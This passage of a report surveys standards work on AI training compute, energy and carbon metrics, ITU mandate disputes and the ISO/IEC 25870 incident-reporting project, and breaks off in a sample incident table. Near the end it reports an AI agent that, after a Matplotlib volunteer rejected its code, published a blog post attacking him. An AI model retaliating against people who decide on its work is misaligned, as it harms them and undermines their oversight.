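No formal standards body appears to have a project specifically on reporting training compute. The best overview is Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. It lists the major projects of JTC 21 and SC 42, none of which deals with such reporting, but it covers only about 30 of the 83 projects that the two committees had under development. ITU and ISO/IEC groups are working on training efficiency, and the Frontier Model Forum's standards project concerns risk management.

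European standards bodies have made more progress on AI's environmental impact than on compute. In March 2025, CEN and CENELEC published *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report on how to quantify that impact over AI's life cycle. The catalogue entry does not link the report to any EU directive or regulation.

JTC 21 is developing a full standard, prEN 18287, on the environmental impact of AI systems and services. It will contain a harmonised method for calculating that impact and guidelines for reporting it, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation*. The committee's working group 4 began the project on 6 October 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project entry of the German national body DIN, dates the draft to November 2026. Environmental impact is not among the ten subjects in the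 Commission's request, so the finished standard would not automatically bring a presumption of conformity.

Arcep (2025), the French telecommunications regulator, quoted Article 40 in a response to a Commission consultation and supported standards for a common framework to measure AI's environmental impact.

The Commission has started to develop its own measurement framework. It held a consultation on the energy consumption of AI from April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The answers feed into a study commissioned by the Commission and may lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission thinks a full picture requires data on computational resources as well as on electricity and hardware. If the study produces a usable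 method, the Commission will have a much firmer basis for the request that Article 40(2) requires, and compute may enter European standards as an input to an energy figure.

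## Compute and energy metrics for AI training at ITU, ISO and IEC

The European Commission is still studying how to measure AI's energy consumption, but ITU-T has worked on related measurements since at least 2020, when it published a benchmark for AI chips. Its study groups have since begun work on the power drawn by training systems, the energy a chatbot uses to answer and the reuse of old chips. ISO and IEC published guidance on efficient training in June 2026. These projects deal with hardware performance and would not require developers to report how much compute went into a model.

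### F.FRES: from proposal to technical report

On 23 September 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, sent *Proposed new work item on Energy Efficiency metrics and Evaluation Requirements* (2025) to ITU-T's Study Group 21, which covers multimedia. The proposal concerned systems for training and running foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The work item was provisionally named F.FRES, after the F series of ITU-T Recommendations.

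The study group met in Geneva from 6 to 17 October. By 16 October an editor had produced a draft under a new name, TR.FRES, and a slightly different title, ITU's *Power Efficiency metrics and Evaluation Requirements for Foundation Model Training* (2025). TR stands for Technical Report, an informative document that an ITU-T study group can agree on without using either approval procedure for Recommendations. CAICT had a draft about three weeks after its proposal, but it was a weaker kind of document than the original name suggested.

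ITU restricts the proposal, the draft and ITU's *Report of the second meeting of Study Group 21* (2025) to its members, so outsiders can't see who asked for the change or why. The change may reflect a division of labour with Study Group 5, which handles the environment and climate. On 16 October, the date of the draft report, CAICT sent that group a similar proposal, *Energy efficiency metrics and measurement methodology for AI large model* (2025). By 5 November, the justification form for a new Recommendation on this subject was in its second version (ITU, 2025). If Study Group 5 was going to write the full Recommendation on energy, Study Group 21 had less reason to write one too.

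The public entries for F.FRES name no supporters besides CAICT and give no target date. ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark*, an overview of Study Group 21's work, lists TR.FRES as a 2025 technical report and gives throughput per watt as an example of its metrics.

Throughput is the amount of work a system does per second, such as the number of tokens it processes. An operator would run a training job, measure the tokens processed per second and the power draw, and divide the first by the second. A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per watt are the same as tokens per joule, and the switch from "energy" to "power" in the title matters less than it seems.

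Measured efficiency can vary greatly with where the operator puts the meter and which model it uses. If a data centre draws 20 megawatts but its chips draw only 14, metering at the chips makes the same system look over 40 per cent more efficient. A dense model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as many operations per token, so it scores far worse on the same hardware. Operators can compare their figures only if they agree on the metering point and the model, and that agreement is the main thing a standard could contribute here.

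### L.QA_AI: testing used chips

L.QA_AI is about what to do with AI hardware that an operator wants to replace. The co-rapporteurs of Question 7/5, the experts who lead that part of Study Group 5's work, submitted the proposal on 15 June 2026, six days after the group's meeting began, and revised it the next day (ITU, 2026). ITU's listing does not show which member first suggested the topic.

Six Chinese organisations support the work: the grid operator State Grid, the telecommunications companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, CAICT, and Wuhan University. ITU's *Quality assessment and verification of AI computing power resources for reuse* (2026) shows that the project entered the work programme on 1 July 2026 as a future Recommendation. It has medium priority and a target date of 2028, and will go through the Alternative Approval Process, the faster track for technical texts.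 Its status in July 2026 was "under study".

An operator would test used processors against baseline requirements and measure their performance by a fixed procedure. The results would help the operator decide whether to keep a device in service, take it apart for components or send it for material recovery. A chip that has lost a tenth of its speed might be a poor choice for a large training cluster, where thousands of chips often wait for the slowest one, but still be good enough for answering users' questions. The stated aims are lower carbon emissions, less electronic waste and longer equipment life.

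None of this records what a chip computed during its working life. At most, a hardware-based estimate of training compute for a cluster of second-hand chips could be more accurate if it started from their measured speed instead of the manufacturer's figure.

### ISO/IEC TS 42112: advice on efficient training

SC 42 took a different approach and wrote advice for people who run training jobs. ISO/IEC TS 42112, *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization*, is a 17-page Technical Specification published in June 2026. It defines improving efficiency as shortening the training run, using less hardware or making better use of the hardware. Energy is not a separate part of the definition, although a shorter run on the same machines will usually use less energy.

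Much of the advice concerns dividing the work among many chips. With data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the model and trains on a different part of the data. With model parallelism, each chip holds only part of the model, which is necessary when the model is too large for one chip. In both cases the chips must exchange results, and ISO/IEC suggest ways to reduce the time chips spend waiting, such as compressing the data or letting a chip continue before the others have all finished.

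Failures also cause waste. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training, so that they can resume from the last one when a machine breaks down. Saving a checkpoint also takes time, so the guidance includes methods for copying the model while the computation continues.

Such improvements can leave the training compute unchanged. In the earlier example of a hardware-based estimate, a 60-day run at 40 per cent utilisation came to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer raised utilisation to 50 per cent, the same training would take 48 days, but the figure to compare with the EU threshold would not change. Other advice, such as stopping a run once the model no longer improves, could lower that figure.

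SC 42 used this Technical Specification to give guidance, although such documents may also contain requirements. ISO/IEC suggest that the information in it can help people compare training strategies. No clause is devoted to metrics or reporting, so a company could follow all of the advice without publishing anything about its models.

### Benchmark, efficiency metric and disclosure duty

A company choosing between two clusters to train a model with 405 billion parameters can use a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. It runs the same short job on both clusters, with the same model and data. If cluster A processes 2.6 million tokens per second and cluster B processes 2 million, A is faster on this benchmark.

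However, cluster A draws 20 megawatts and B only 12, so A processes 0.13 tokens per joule and B about 0.17. B is more efficient by this metric, which relates the work done to the energy used.

The company is in a hurry, so it picks cluster A and trains the model for 60 days. The run processes about 13.5 trillion tokens, takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and consumes 28,800 megawatt-hours. A disclosure duty would require the company to give such totals to a regulator or the public. Nobody could work them out from the benchmark or the efficiency metric alone, because neither depends on training time. Six days of training on cluster A would have given the same benchmark result and efficiency figure, but a total of only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

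A standard efficiency metric would still make a disclosure duty easier to enforce. If the company reported 13.5 trillion tokens and 15,000 megawatt-hours, a regulator that knew the cluster usually processed 0.13 tokens per joule could calculate that the run should have used almost twice as much energy and ask for an explanation.

ITU-T's published benchmarks include F.748.11 (2020), which provides reference models for testing AI chips on training and inference (running a finished model), and F.748.18 (2022), which provides baseline workloads for measuring the computing power of AI systems that support multimedia services. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), or F.748.44, is for testing models rather than hardware. Study Group 21 has also set requirements for computing clusters in ITU's *Requirements for foundation model training and inference cluster system* (2025), or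 F.748.78, which ITU approved on 14 December 2025. TR.FRES adds an efficiency metric. A duty to disclose training runs would have to come from a law such as the EU AI Act, a contract or a voluntary commitment.

### Who supports the ITU-T projects

ITU-T is somewhat more open than ISO and IEC about who is behind a standard, because entries in its public work programme often list the members that support a project. Besides L.QA_AI, Study Group 5's projects on computing and energy include:

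- L.DLEE, on the energy efficiency of deep learning: ITU's *Deep Learning Computation Energy Efficiency Evaluation Framework and Metrics*
- L.MM_Computing_power, on computing in general: ITU's *Computing power efficiency matrix and measurement methodology*
- L.EE_Token, on the energy and carbon cost of inference: ITU's *Token-Based Evaluation Framework for Energy and Carbon Efficiency of AI Inference*
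- L.1311, on servers that combine different types of processor: ITU's *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for heterogeneous servers* (2025)

ITU's Study Group 11 has a related project, *Computing power resource measurement model and parameters for large language model inference* (Q.MP-LLM-FN), on the computing resources that language models need when they answer users.

| Project | Listed supporters | Target date or status |
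|---|---|---|
| L.DLEE | China, China Telecom, State Grid, Republic of Korea | 2026 |
| L.MM_Computing_power | China, Tencent, China Telecom, Huawei | 2025, in an entry from the 2022–2024 study period |
| L.EE_Token | China Telecom, Huawei, China Information Communication Technologies Group | December 2028 |
| Q.MP-LLM-FN | China Unicom, China Telecom, China Mobile | End of 2027 |
| L.QA_AI | State Grid, Wuhan University, CAICT, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | 2028 |
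| L.1311 | Huawei, Telecom Italia | Approved 29 July 2025 |

Four of the six projects have only Chinese supporters. Korea supports one of the others, and Telecom Italia backed L.1311, which ITU developed with the European body ETSI. No American company or government agency is on any of the supporter lists. This is a small selection of projects on one subject, so it does not show who dominates ITU as a whole. The lists are also incomplete, since the entry for F.748.78 has no supporters.

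The projects overlap with each other and with work elsewhere. IOWN Global Forum (2026), an industry group for optical and wireless networks, describes energy-efficiency metrics as "deeply fragmented" among ISO, IEC, ITU-T and two other standards organisations, with further metrics specific to data centres and networks. CAICT probably added to the overlap by making similar proposals to two study groups within a month.

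### Explanations for Chinese participation

The simplest explanation is industrial need. State Grid supplies electricity and the three telecommunications companies run networks and data centres, so they have practical reasons to want common ways of measuring power use and of deciding which old chips are worth keeping. American export controls on advanced chips would strengthen the case for reuse. The projects fit this explanation well, because a test procedure for used processors is an unlikely choice for anyone mainly seeking political influence.

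However, these companies' interests are hard to separate from those of the Chinese state. State Grid and the three telecommunications companies are state-owned, CAICT belongs to a ministry, and China itself supports two of the projects as a Member State. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study of China's statements on AI at the United Nations, concludes that these statements help China present itself as both a maker and an implementer of global rules. This evidence of a strategy in UN diplomacy makes a similar one in technical standards more plausible, but the study isn't about ITU's standards work.

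ITU-T also makes it easy to start a project, because companies can propose topics and no ballot follows. L.QA_AI entered the work programme 16 days after the co-rapporteurs submitted it. A few active members can therefore fill a work programme when others do not take part. American developers could propose their own metrics through the same procedure, but they seem to prefer other venues.

Low barriers and industrial need are enough to explain the pattern in the table. A state strategy might well exist too, but it would produce much the same lists of supporters. Later use of the standards would be better evidence of whether there is one, for instance if Chinese authorities required them in public procurement or encouraged other governments to write them into law.

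### ITU's mandate on AI up to 2025

ITU-T can take up these projects because its Member States have agreed that ITU should work on AI, though they disagree about how far this work should go. The main text is Resolution 214, which the Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest decision-making body, adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The conference meets every four years. Only Member States can vote, while companies and other organisations attend as observers (Internet Society, *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, 2026).

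Western governments started the resolution, which combines two drafts. One is Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). The other is *Artificial intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), from CEPT, the regional organisation of European telecommunications authorities. ICTs are information and communication technologies.

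Two years later, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets the direction of ITU-T's work, met in New Delhi. The United States again asked for a resolution on AI, this time with Australia and Canada. Their draft, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), limited the work to AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs".

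The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional organisation of governments, had a rival draft, apparently for the same assembly. APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* describes the draft's aim as ensuring AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications and ICTs. A China Telecom delegate led work on the draft, helped by delegates from India, Malaysia and Iran.

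The assembly adopted Resolution 101. Its title keeps the American, Australian and Canadian draft's limit to telecommunications and ICTs, and does not mention safety or trustworthiness. The resolution gave ITU-T an explicit mandate for AI standards but limited it to the organisation's traditional field. The main disagreement visible in the drafts was over this scope, not whether ITU-T should write AI standards.

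ITU's development sector followed with its own AI resolution in 2025. Egypt proposed the resolution and addressed concerns from regional groups and individual countries before members reached consensus, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

In 2025, ITU's Secretary-General ordered a review of the organization's AI projects, which covered more than 100 activities and considered whether to expand, keep or end each one, according to the Chinese edition of ITU's report on Resolution 214 (2026). The English edition, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, mentions a request for additional funding.

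### The 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference

At the next Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, the United States wanted to restrict the resolution it had helped to create. Its proposal on Resolution 214 was an addendum to the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which ITU posted on 25 October. The proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. This account comes from the consultant Anthony Rutkowski in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article whose title indicates that he wants to keep the resolution.

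Five other proposals on the same resolution came from the African Telecommunication Union, CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Rutkowski calls these proposals modest, so the United States is the only state known to have sought a broad restriction of ITU's AI work.

The American proposal would hardly have affected technical work such as a throughput-per-watt metric or a test for used chips, but it would have mattered for a Recommendation on what developers should report to regulators. It would have been hard to argue that such a text did not support AI governance, even if it consisted mostly of definitions and units.

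The Internet Society, a non-profit Sector Member of ITU-T, took a milder position before the conference. It supported ITU studies on AI as long as they stayed within ITU's technical remit and did not duplicate work in other standards bodies and UN processes. That position would allow work on energy metrics, but proponents of a general project on AI safety reporting would have to show why it belonged at ITU.

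The Member States agreed by consensus on a general commitment to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and help developing countries build AI skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). ITU's standards work on AI therefore continues, and the emphasis on efficiency suits projects like those in Study Group 5.

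CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of ITU's 194 Member States attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its formal results. A missing signature does not necessarily mean that a state objected. ITU posted the provisional text on 27 November 2026 but restricted access to authorised users, so at the end of that month the public could not yet see whether the United States had got any of its limits into Resolution 214.

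## Carbon and energy reporting through a consortium specification and a French-led roadmap

The Green Software Foundation, a consortium of technology companies, consultancies and banks, wrote the specification that became the ISO/IEC standard for measuring the carbon emissions of software. It entered JTC 1 through the PAS route, the former procedure for finished outside specifications. The consortium has since written a version for AI. The French environment ministry has instead brought standards organisations together since October 2024 to coordinate their work on AI's environmental impact and avoid conflicting methods.

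### From a consortium text to ISO/IEC 21031

The Green Software Foundation is a non-profit under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. Its steering members include Accenture, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and UBS, according to its *Measure What Matters*. The consortium announced its plan for a Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) score in June 2021 and published version 1.0 of the specification in March 2022. Its *Standards / SCI* names the working group's two chairs, one from the consultancy BCG and one from WattTime, a non-profit that supplies data on electricity grid emissions. Only employees of member organisations could join the working group, but anyone could comment on the draft in a public forum.

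Two years later the specification became ISO/IEC 21031:2024. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) credits the text to the Linux Foundation and records that JTC 1 adopted it under the PAS procedure. Only an approved submitter could use that procedure, so the Linux Foundation almost certainly submitted the text to JTC 1. The draft must have met the usual thresholds for a draft International Standard, but the vote count does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it passed easily.

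The national bodies seem to have changed very little when they adopted version 1.0. The text still follows the Linux Foundation's editorial rules instead of ISO's. The larger change came afterwards from the consortium, the Green Software Foundation, which was already offering readers version 1.1 when it announced the new standard in *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Achieves ISO Standard Status*.

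The working group called the changes in version 1.1 editorial, according to a copy of the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*, but one of them can alter a score considerably. The ISO/IEC text uses the "marginal" carbon intensity of electricity, meaning the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the power stations that produce more when demand rises. Version 1.1 also allows the grid-wide average. Suppose a grid gets most of its power from nuclear plants and averages 50 g per kilowatt-hour, but a gas plant at 400 g meets any extra demand. A 500-kilowatt-hour job then causes 200 kg of emissions by the marginal method and 25 kg by the average. Two companies could report these different figures for identical jobs and both truthfully say they used the SCI.

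### The formula

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* uses this formula:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R

E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. I is the carbon intensity of that electricity, in grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour. M is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, which come from making and disposing of the equipment. R is the functional unit, such as a query, a user or an hour of operation.

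Because a machine usually runs many programs during its life, M needs a formula of its own:

M = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

Take a server with embodied emissions of 1,400 kg and an expected life of four years, or 35,040 hours. A company reserves the whole server for 1,250 hours to run a chatbot, so M is about 50,000 g. The server draws 400 watts, which adds up to 500 kilowatt-hours, and the local grid emits 400 g per kilowatt-hour. During this time the chatbot answers one million queries:

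((500 × 400) + 50,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.25 g per query

The company must count all the energy the reserved server uses, even in the hours when nobody uses the chatbot. The specification's best feature is that it gives no credit for carbon offsets, renewable energy certificates or contracts to buy green power. The company can lower its score only by using less electricity, using less hardware, or moving the work to a time or place with cleaner electricity.

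### How the unit and the boundary change the score

Before calculating anything, the company decides which parts of the system to include (the software boundary) and which unit to divide by. It must disclose the boundary and the method along with the score. The disclosure is essential, because the same chatbot can have very different scores:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 g per query |
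| Electricity at 50 g per kilowatt-hour, roughly the French level | 0.075 g per query |
| Electricity at 800 g per kilowatt-hour, roughly the Polish level | 0.45 g per query |
| Cooling and other overheads add 60 per cent to the energy | 0.37 g per query |
| Training included, spread over 10 billion queries | 0.29 g per query |
| Training included, spread over one billion queries | 0.65 g per query |
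| Division by 20,000 users instead of one million queries | 12.5 g per user |

The choice of unit can determine whether a change counts as an improvement. Suppose the chatbot's answers average 500 tokens, so 0.25 g per query equals 0.0005 g per token. The company then switches to a model that writes answers twice as long and uses 60 per cent more electricity on the same hardware. The score per query rises to 0.37 g, but the score per token falls to 0.00037 g, so a company that reported per token could present the switch as progress.

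The specification requires a company that measures an improvement to use the same unit, assumptions and method before and after. That makes the score useful for an engineering team tracking its own product. The foundation also promotes the score for comparing different products, but this works only if their makers have chosen the same unit and boundary.

The specification leaves open whether training counts. The boundary must include all supporting systems that "significantly contribute to the software's operation", and the foundation says these systems "may include" the training of machine-learning models. No chatbot could operate without training, so leaving it out is hard to defend. But the specification sets no threshold for "significantly" and does not explain how to spread a single training run over later use. The two training rows in the table assume a run of one million kilowatt-hours,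 or 400 tonnes of emissions. They differ only in the company's guess about how many queries the model will answer in its lifetime.

This kind of score also can't replace a report of total emissions. If queries doubled and total emissions rose by 60 per cent, the score would still improve from 0.25 to 0.20 g per query.

### The version for AI

The consortium has dealt with some of these gaps in a separate specification, SCI for AI. It held workshops with experts from its member organisations in early 2025 and published the results in July as the *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (Green Software Foundation, 2025). A draft followed, and the steering committee ratified the specification around the end of the year.

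The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* explains that the main change is that a provider must measure and disclose two scores. The provider score covers the model's development, training and deployment. The consumer score covers its operation, including inference. Each group thus gets a figure for the emissions it can influence, and providers can no longer leave out training by choosing a narrow boundary.

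The functional unit depends on the system: tokens for language models, inferences for classifiers and FLOP for training efficiency. In the earlier example of a 60-day training run, the cluster used 28,800 megawatt-hours and performed about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. At 400 g per kilowatt-hour, excluding the hardware's embodied emissions, the score is about 0.35 g per 10¹⁵ operations. The developer needs to know its training compute to calculate this score, but can publish the score without revealing that total. Like the throughput-per-watt metric in ITU's TR.FRES, the score does not depend on the length of the run.

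SCI for AI is not an ISO/IEC standard. In July 2026 the Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* listed its status as "Ratified", meaning that the consortium itself had approved it. The timeline planned submission to ISO for the second quarter of 2026, but neither the foundation nor ISO/IEC appears to have announced one. The foundation advertises SCI for AI as an extension of an "ISO-certified" methodology, so buyers could easily assume that the AI version has ISO status too.

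A delay past 5 October 2026 would have subjected the text to the new Adoption Process, which requires it to fill a specific gap in a committee's work programme. The foundation might find such a gap harder to show than it would have been in 2022, because several other organisations are writing methods for assessing AI's environmental impact.

### The French-led roadmap

The French ministry's project began on 10 October 2024 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Ecolab, a unit of the ministry, invited experts from ISO, ITU and the IEEE, an international engineering association that also publishes standards. UNESCO and the OECD joined as partners. After four working meetings, the group published the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2025) at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The group met the standards organisations again on 4 December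 2025 and released an updated version (2026) for the AI Impact Summit in India.

Few people know both AI and environmental assessment well, and reliable data are scarce. The group is concerned that if ISO, ITU and the IEEE each used these few experts to write a method, the results might contradict each other. The roadmap therefore lists what exists, what is under way and what is missing. It does not assign topics to particular organisations, and could hardly do so. The ministry has no vote at ISO or IEC, where France's national body represents the country, and the group notes that standards depend on what members choose to contribute.

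The 2025 version named four areas of work: common indicators with a reporting framework, methods of assessment, practices for reducing the impact, and management systems. The 2026 version added indirect effects, further indicators such as biodiversity and noise, and the public's understanding of the subject. The recommendations on reporting are more specific:

- The indicators should include greenhouse gas emissions, energy, water and raw materials.
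- The assessment should cover the whole life of the system, including the manufacture and disposal of hardware.
- Developers should report both training and use. The 2025 version asked only for separate assessments of the two.
- There should be totals, such as emissions per year, for company reports, and figures per unit of work, such as a token, for customers choosing a system.
- Where AI shares a data centre with other work, the operator should estimate AI's part and document the assumptions instead of leaving it out.

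A company that followed these recommendations would publish far more than an SCI score. The totals and energy figures are the closest match to the resource reporting that Article 40(2) of the EU AI Act calls for. However, the indicators do not include training compute in FLOP. The group defines "AI compute" as the hardware, software and infrastructure behind a model, including the power grid. A reader who saw the term in an environmental standard could easily mistake it for a count of operations.

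The two versions differ on where to start while data remain scarce. In 2025 the group suggested starting with the electricity that equipment consumes in use. A year later it suggested starting with greenhouse gas emissions, saying that energy data are easier to get than the rest. The earlier choice was better for anyone interested in training runs, because the same run, with the same energy use and compute, would cause 16 times as much carbon in Poland as in France, according to the table above.

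Half of the 32 contributors to the roadmap's first version gave France as their country or one of their countries. Employees of Google, IBM, Salesforce and Hugging Face took part, but neither version lists anyone from a Chinese organisation. Chinese companies and institutes support most of ITU-T's projects on the energy efficiency of AI computing, so a roadmap meant to coordinate international work lacks contributors from some of the most active organisations in the field.

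### ITU's report on what to measure

ITU reached similar conclusions through another group. In ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a team with members from companies such as HSBC, Mastercard and Decathlon reviewed existing methods for assessing AI's environmental impact. One drafter works for the Green Software Foundation, and the reviewers included a Google employee who sits on the foundation's AI committee. The report is not a Recommendation and does not bind ITU's members.

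Its most useful part covers the energy used in training. Most studies estimate this by multiplying the chips' power rating by the training time and the utilisation rate. This leaves out other processors, memory, networks and cooling, which together took 30 per cent of the power in the earlier example of a 20-megawatt data centre. ITU's team wants developers to measure the whole system's energy use instead of relying on estimates.

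The team also found that studies define training differently. They usually leave out the research phase, in which developers train, adjust and discard many models, although its emissions can exceed those of the final run. The report therefore recommends that energy figures include every training iteration and tuning step. The French-led group agrees that failed runs have an environmental impact but says they are hard to attribute to a particular system.

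This is nearly the opposite of the rules for counting training compute. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both leave out most failed experiments, which add nothing to the finished model's capabilities but affect the climate as much as successful ones. On distillation, the Commission leaves out the training of the parent model, while the roadmap calls on assessors to consider a model's whole "genealogy".

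Each boundary suits its own purpose, but problems could arise if a single standard tried to serve both, or if a regulator divided an energy figure from one by a compute figure from the other. If abandoned experiments used as much energy as the final run, the environmental total would be twice what the compute total suggests, and an accurate report would look like an error. An energy standard could avoid this by having developers report the final run and the research phase separately.

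ITU's team also objects to reports that give only carbon figures, because offsets and purchased certificates can hide how much energy a company used once it has been converted into emissions. The team prefers reports that give the underlying figures for energy, water and minerals and show the conversion. The SCI's ban on offsets solves part of this problem, but the published score still combines electricity and hardware in one number.

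The report suggests that regulators set common accounting rules and require disclosure of emissions per token or per request for public AI tools. This disclosure would help customers compare services, but it would do little for oversight of training, because nobody has agreed on how to divide a training run's emissions among future requests.

### The projects that followed

Many of the projects in the 2026 roadmap were already in the 2025 one, so the ministry's initiative cannot have started them. Comparing the two lists shows which ones are new:

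| Project | Subject | In the 2025 roadmap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Environmental sustainability of AI systems | Yes | Published in 2025 |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | Environmentally sustainable AI | Yes | Published in 2025 |
| ITU-T L.1801, also ETSI ES 204 135 | Assessing the environmental impact of AI systems | Yes, apparently under the name L.ClimAI | Published by February 2026 |
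| IEEE P7100 | Measuring the environmental impact of AI systems | Yes | Due in 2026 |
| prEN 18287 | Guidelines and metrics for environmental impact | No | Due in 2026 |
| ITU-T L.Suppl.ExamplesAI | Examples of assessments | No | Due in 2026 |
| ITU-T L.Score_AI | Scoring AI systems by environmental impact | No | Due in 2027 |
| ITU-T L.AggregatedAI | Impact of AI in a city, a country or the world | No | Due in 2027 |
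| ISO/IEC TR 25953 | AI and the provisioning of IT and data centres | No | Stage 20.00 in June 2026 |

ITU-T has made good use of the time since the first roadmap. L.1801 appears to have begun as guidelines on greenhouse gases alone and now covers environmental impact more broadly, in line with the roadmap's advice. Three of the new projects in the table continue work on the same subject. But new work is easy to start at ITU-T, so these projects might well have begun without the roadmap.

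The IEEE's P7100 (the "P" marks a standard still in development) is the project most directly about measurement. In 2019, the IEEE published a method for calculating the emissions of computing and network infrastructure in near real time (IEEE 1922.2). A member of the P7100 working group contributed to the roadmap. P7100's expected publication date has slipped from 2025 to 2026, and the French-led group calls all such dates tentative.

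The new ISO/IEC project is TR 25953, under JTC 1's subcommittee SC 39. In June 2026 it was newly registered in the work programme (stage 20.00), according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — IT and sustainability*. The roadmap from four months earlier does not mention it, so there is no direct evidence that the roadmap led to the project. As a Technical Report, TR 25953 cannot recommend a metric or require anyone to report one.

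The 2026 roadmap omits some proposals that appeared in the 2025 version but that no standards body had yet accepted, among them an ISO extension of the SCI to AI, planned for 2027, and sustainability labels for AI systems. They were probably dropped because the 2026 version has no category for such proposals. The SCI extension's absence also suggests that ISO/IEC had not taken it up by February 2026. The dropped proposal closest to compute reporting was a "consolidated AI resource utilization reporting method", planned for 2028, which the 2025 roadmap listed without naming an organisation.

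## A common format for AI incident reports at ISO and IEC

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a more direct route than the French ministry. In spring 2025 it presented SC 42 with a finished framework for reporting AI incidents and asked the committee to turn it into an international standard, which SC 42 agreed to do. The resulting project, ISO/IEC 25870, will list what an incident report should contain but will not require anyone to write one.

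*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that severe incidents are inevitable over time in systems as complex as general-purpose AI, and that audits before release may not prevent all of them. Regulators and developers therefore have to learn from incident reports after release, which is easier if reports from different countries contain the same kinds of information.

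### From an OECD paper to an SC 42 project

An OECD expert group with more than 60 members began work on the framework in 2023. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, a Slovenian research institute and two American bodies, one of them the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that works through the OECD, approved the text on 13 December 2024. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the framework and recommends working with standards organisations to spread it.

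The best account of what happened next comes from Michael Garris, the editor of the ISO/IEC project, whom NIST lists as an adviser at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Garris writes in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the OECD made its request at SC 42's plenary meeting and the committee approved a new work item. So the OECD text was the project's starting point. The published text of the proposal does not name the formal proposer, which was probably SC 42 itself, as with the guidance on generative AI risks six months earlier.

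*Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a proposal that BSI, the British national body, published for comment, argues that a common format is needed now because laws are starting to require incident reports and countries will otherwise develop incompatible forms. Aligning those forms later would take longer and cost more. This is a better argument than most proposals for AI standards can offer, since the laws already exist.

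The ballot opened on 11 April 2025 and had a target date of 4 July, according to ISO's list of new work items for that month. ISO registered the project in SC 42's work programme on 7 July. The proposal must therefore have won the necessary majority and attracted enough experts, but the vote count does not appear to be public. The work went to WG 1, the working group for foundational standards, according to DIN's project page.

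Progress since then has been slow. The April 2025 list gave the project an 18-month schedule, which would have ended in January 2027. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Garris gave a target of 19 October 2027, 27 months after registration. The text was then a working draft at stage 20.00, and the committee draft and national bodies' votes were still to come. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still listed the project at that stage in June 2026.

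The project's title has narrowed. The proposal was for a "common reporting framework". By January 2026, the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian national standards body, listed the project as *Artificial intelligence — Reporting for AI incidents*, and by June the title covered only "data elements for reporting". The last version is the most accurate, because the working group is designing the contents of a form, not a reporting system.

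### A report on one incident

A data element is one item in a report, with a name and a defined kind of answer. "Date of first known occurrence" takes a date. "Harm type" takes one or more choices from a list, so a computer can count the reports of physical harm, for example. "Description of the incident" takes free text, which allows more detail but is harder to compare.

In February 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project expects a human contributor. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh documented the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

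SC 42's working draft is not public, so the report below uses fields from the OECD framework. An asterisk marks the mandatory ones.

| Field | Entry | On the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Title* | AI agent publishes attack on a software volunteer | Known |
| Description* | The agent's code was rejected, and it responded with a hostile blog post | Known |
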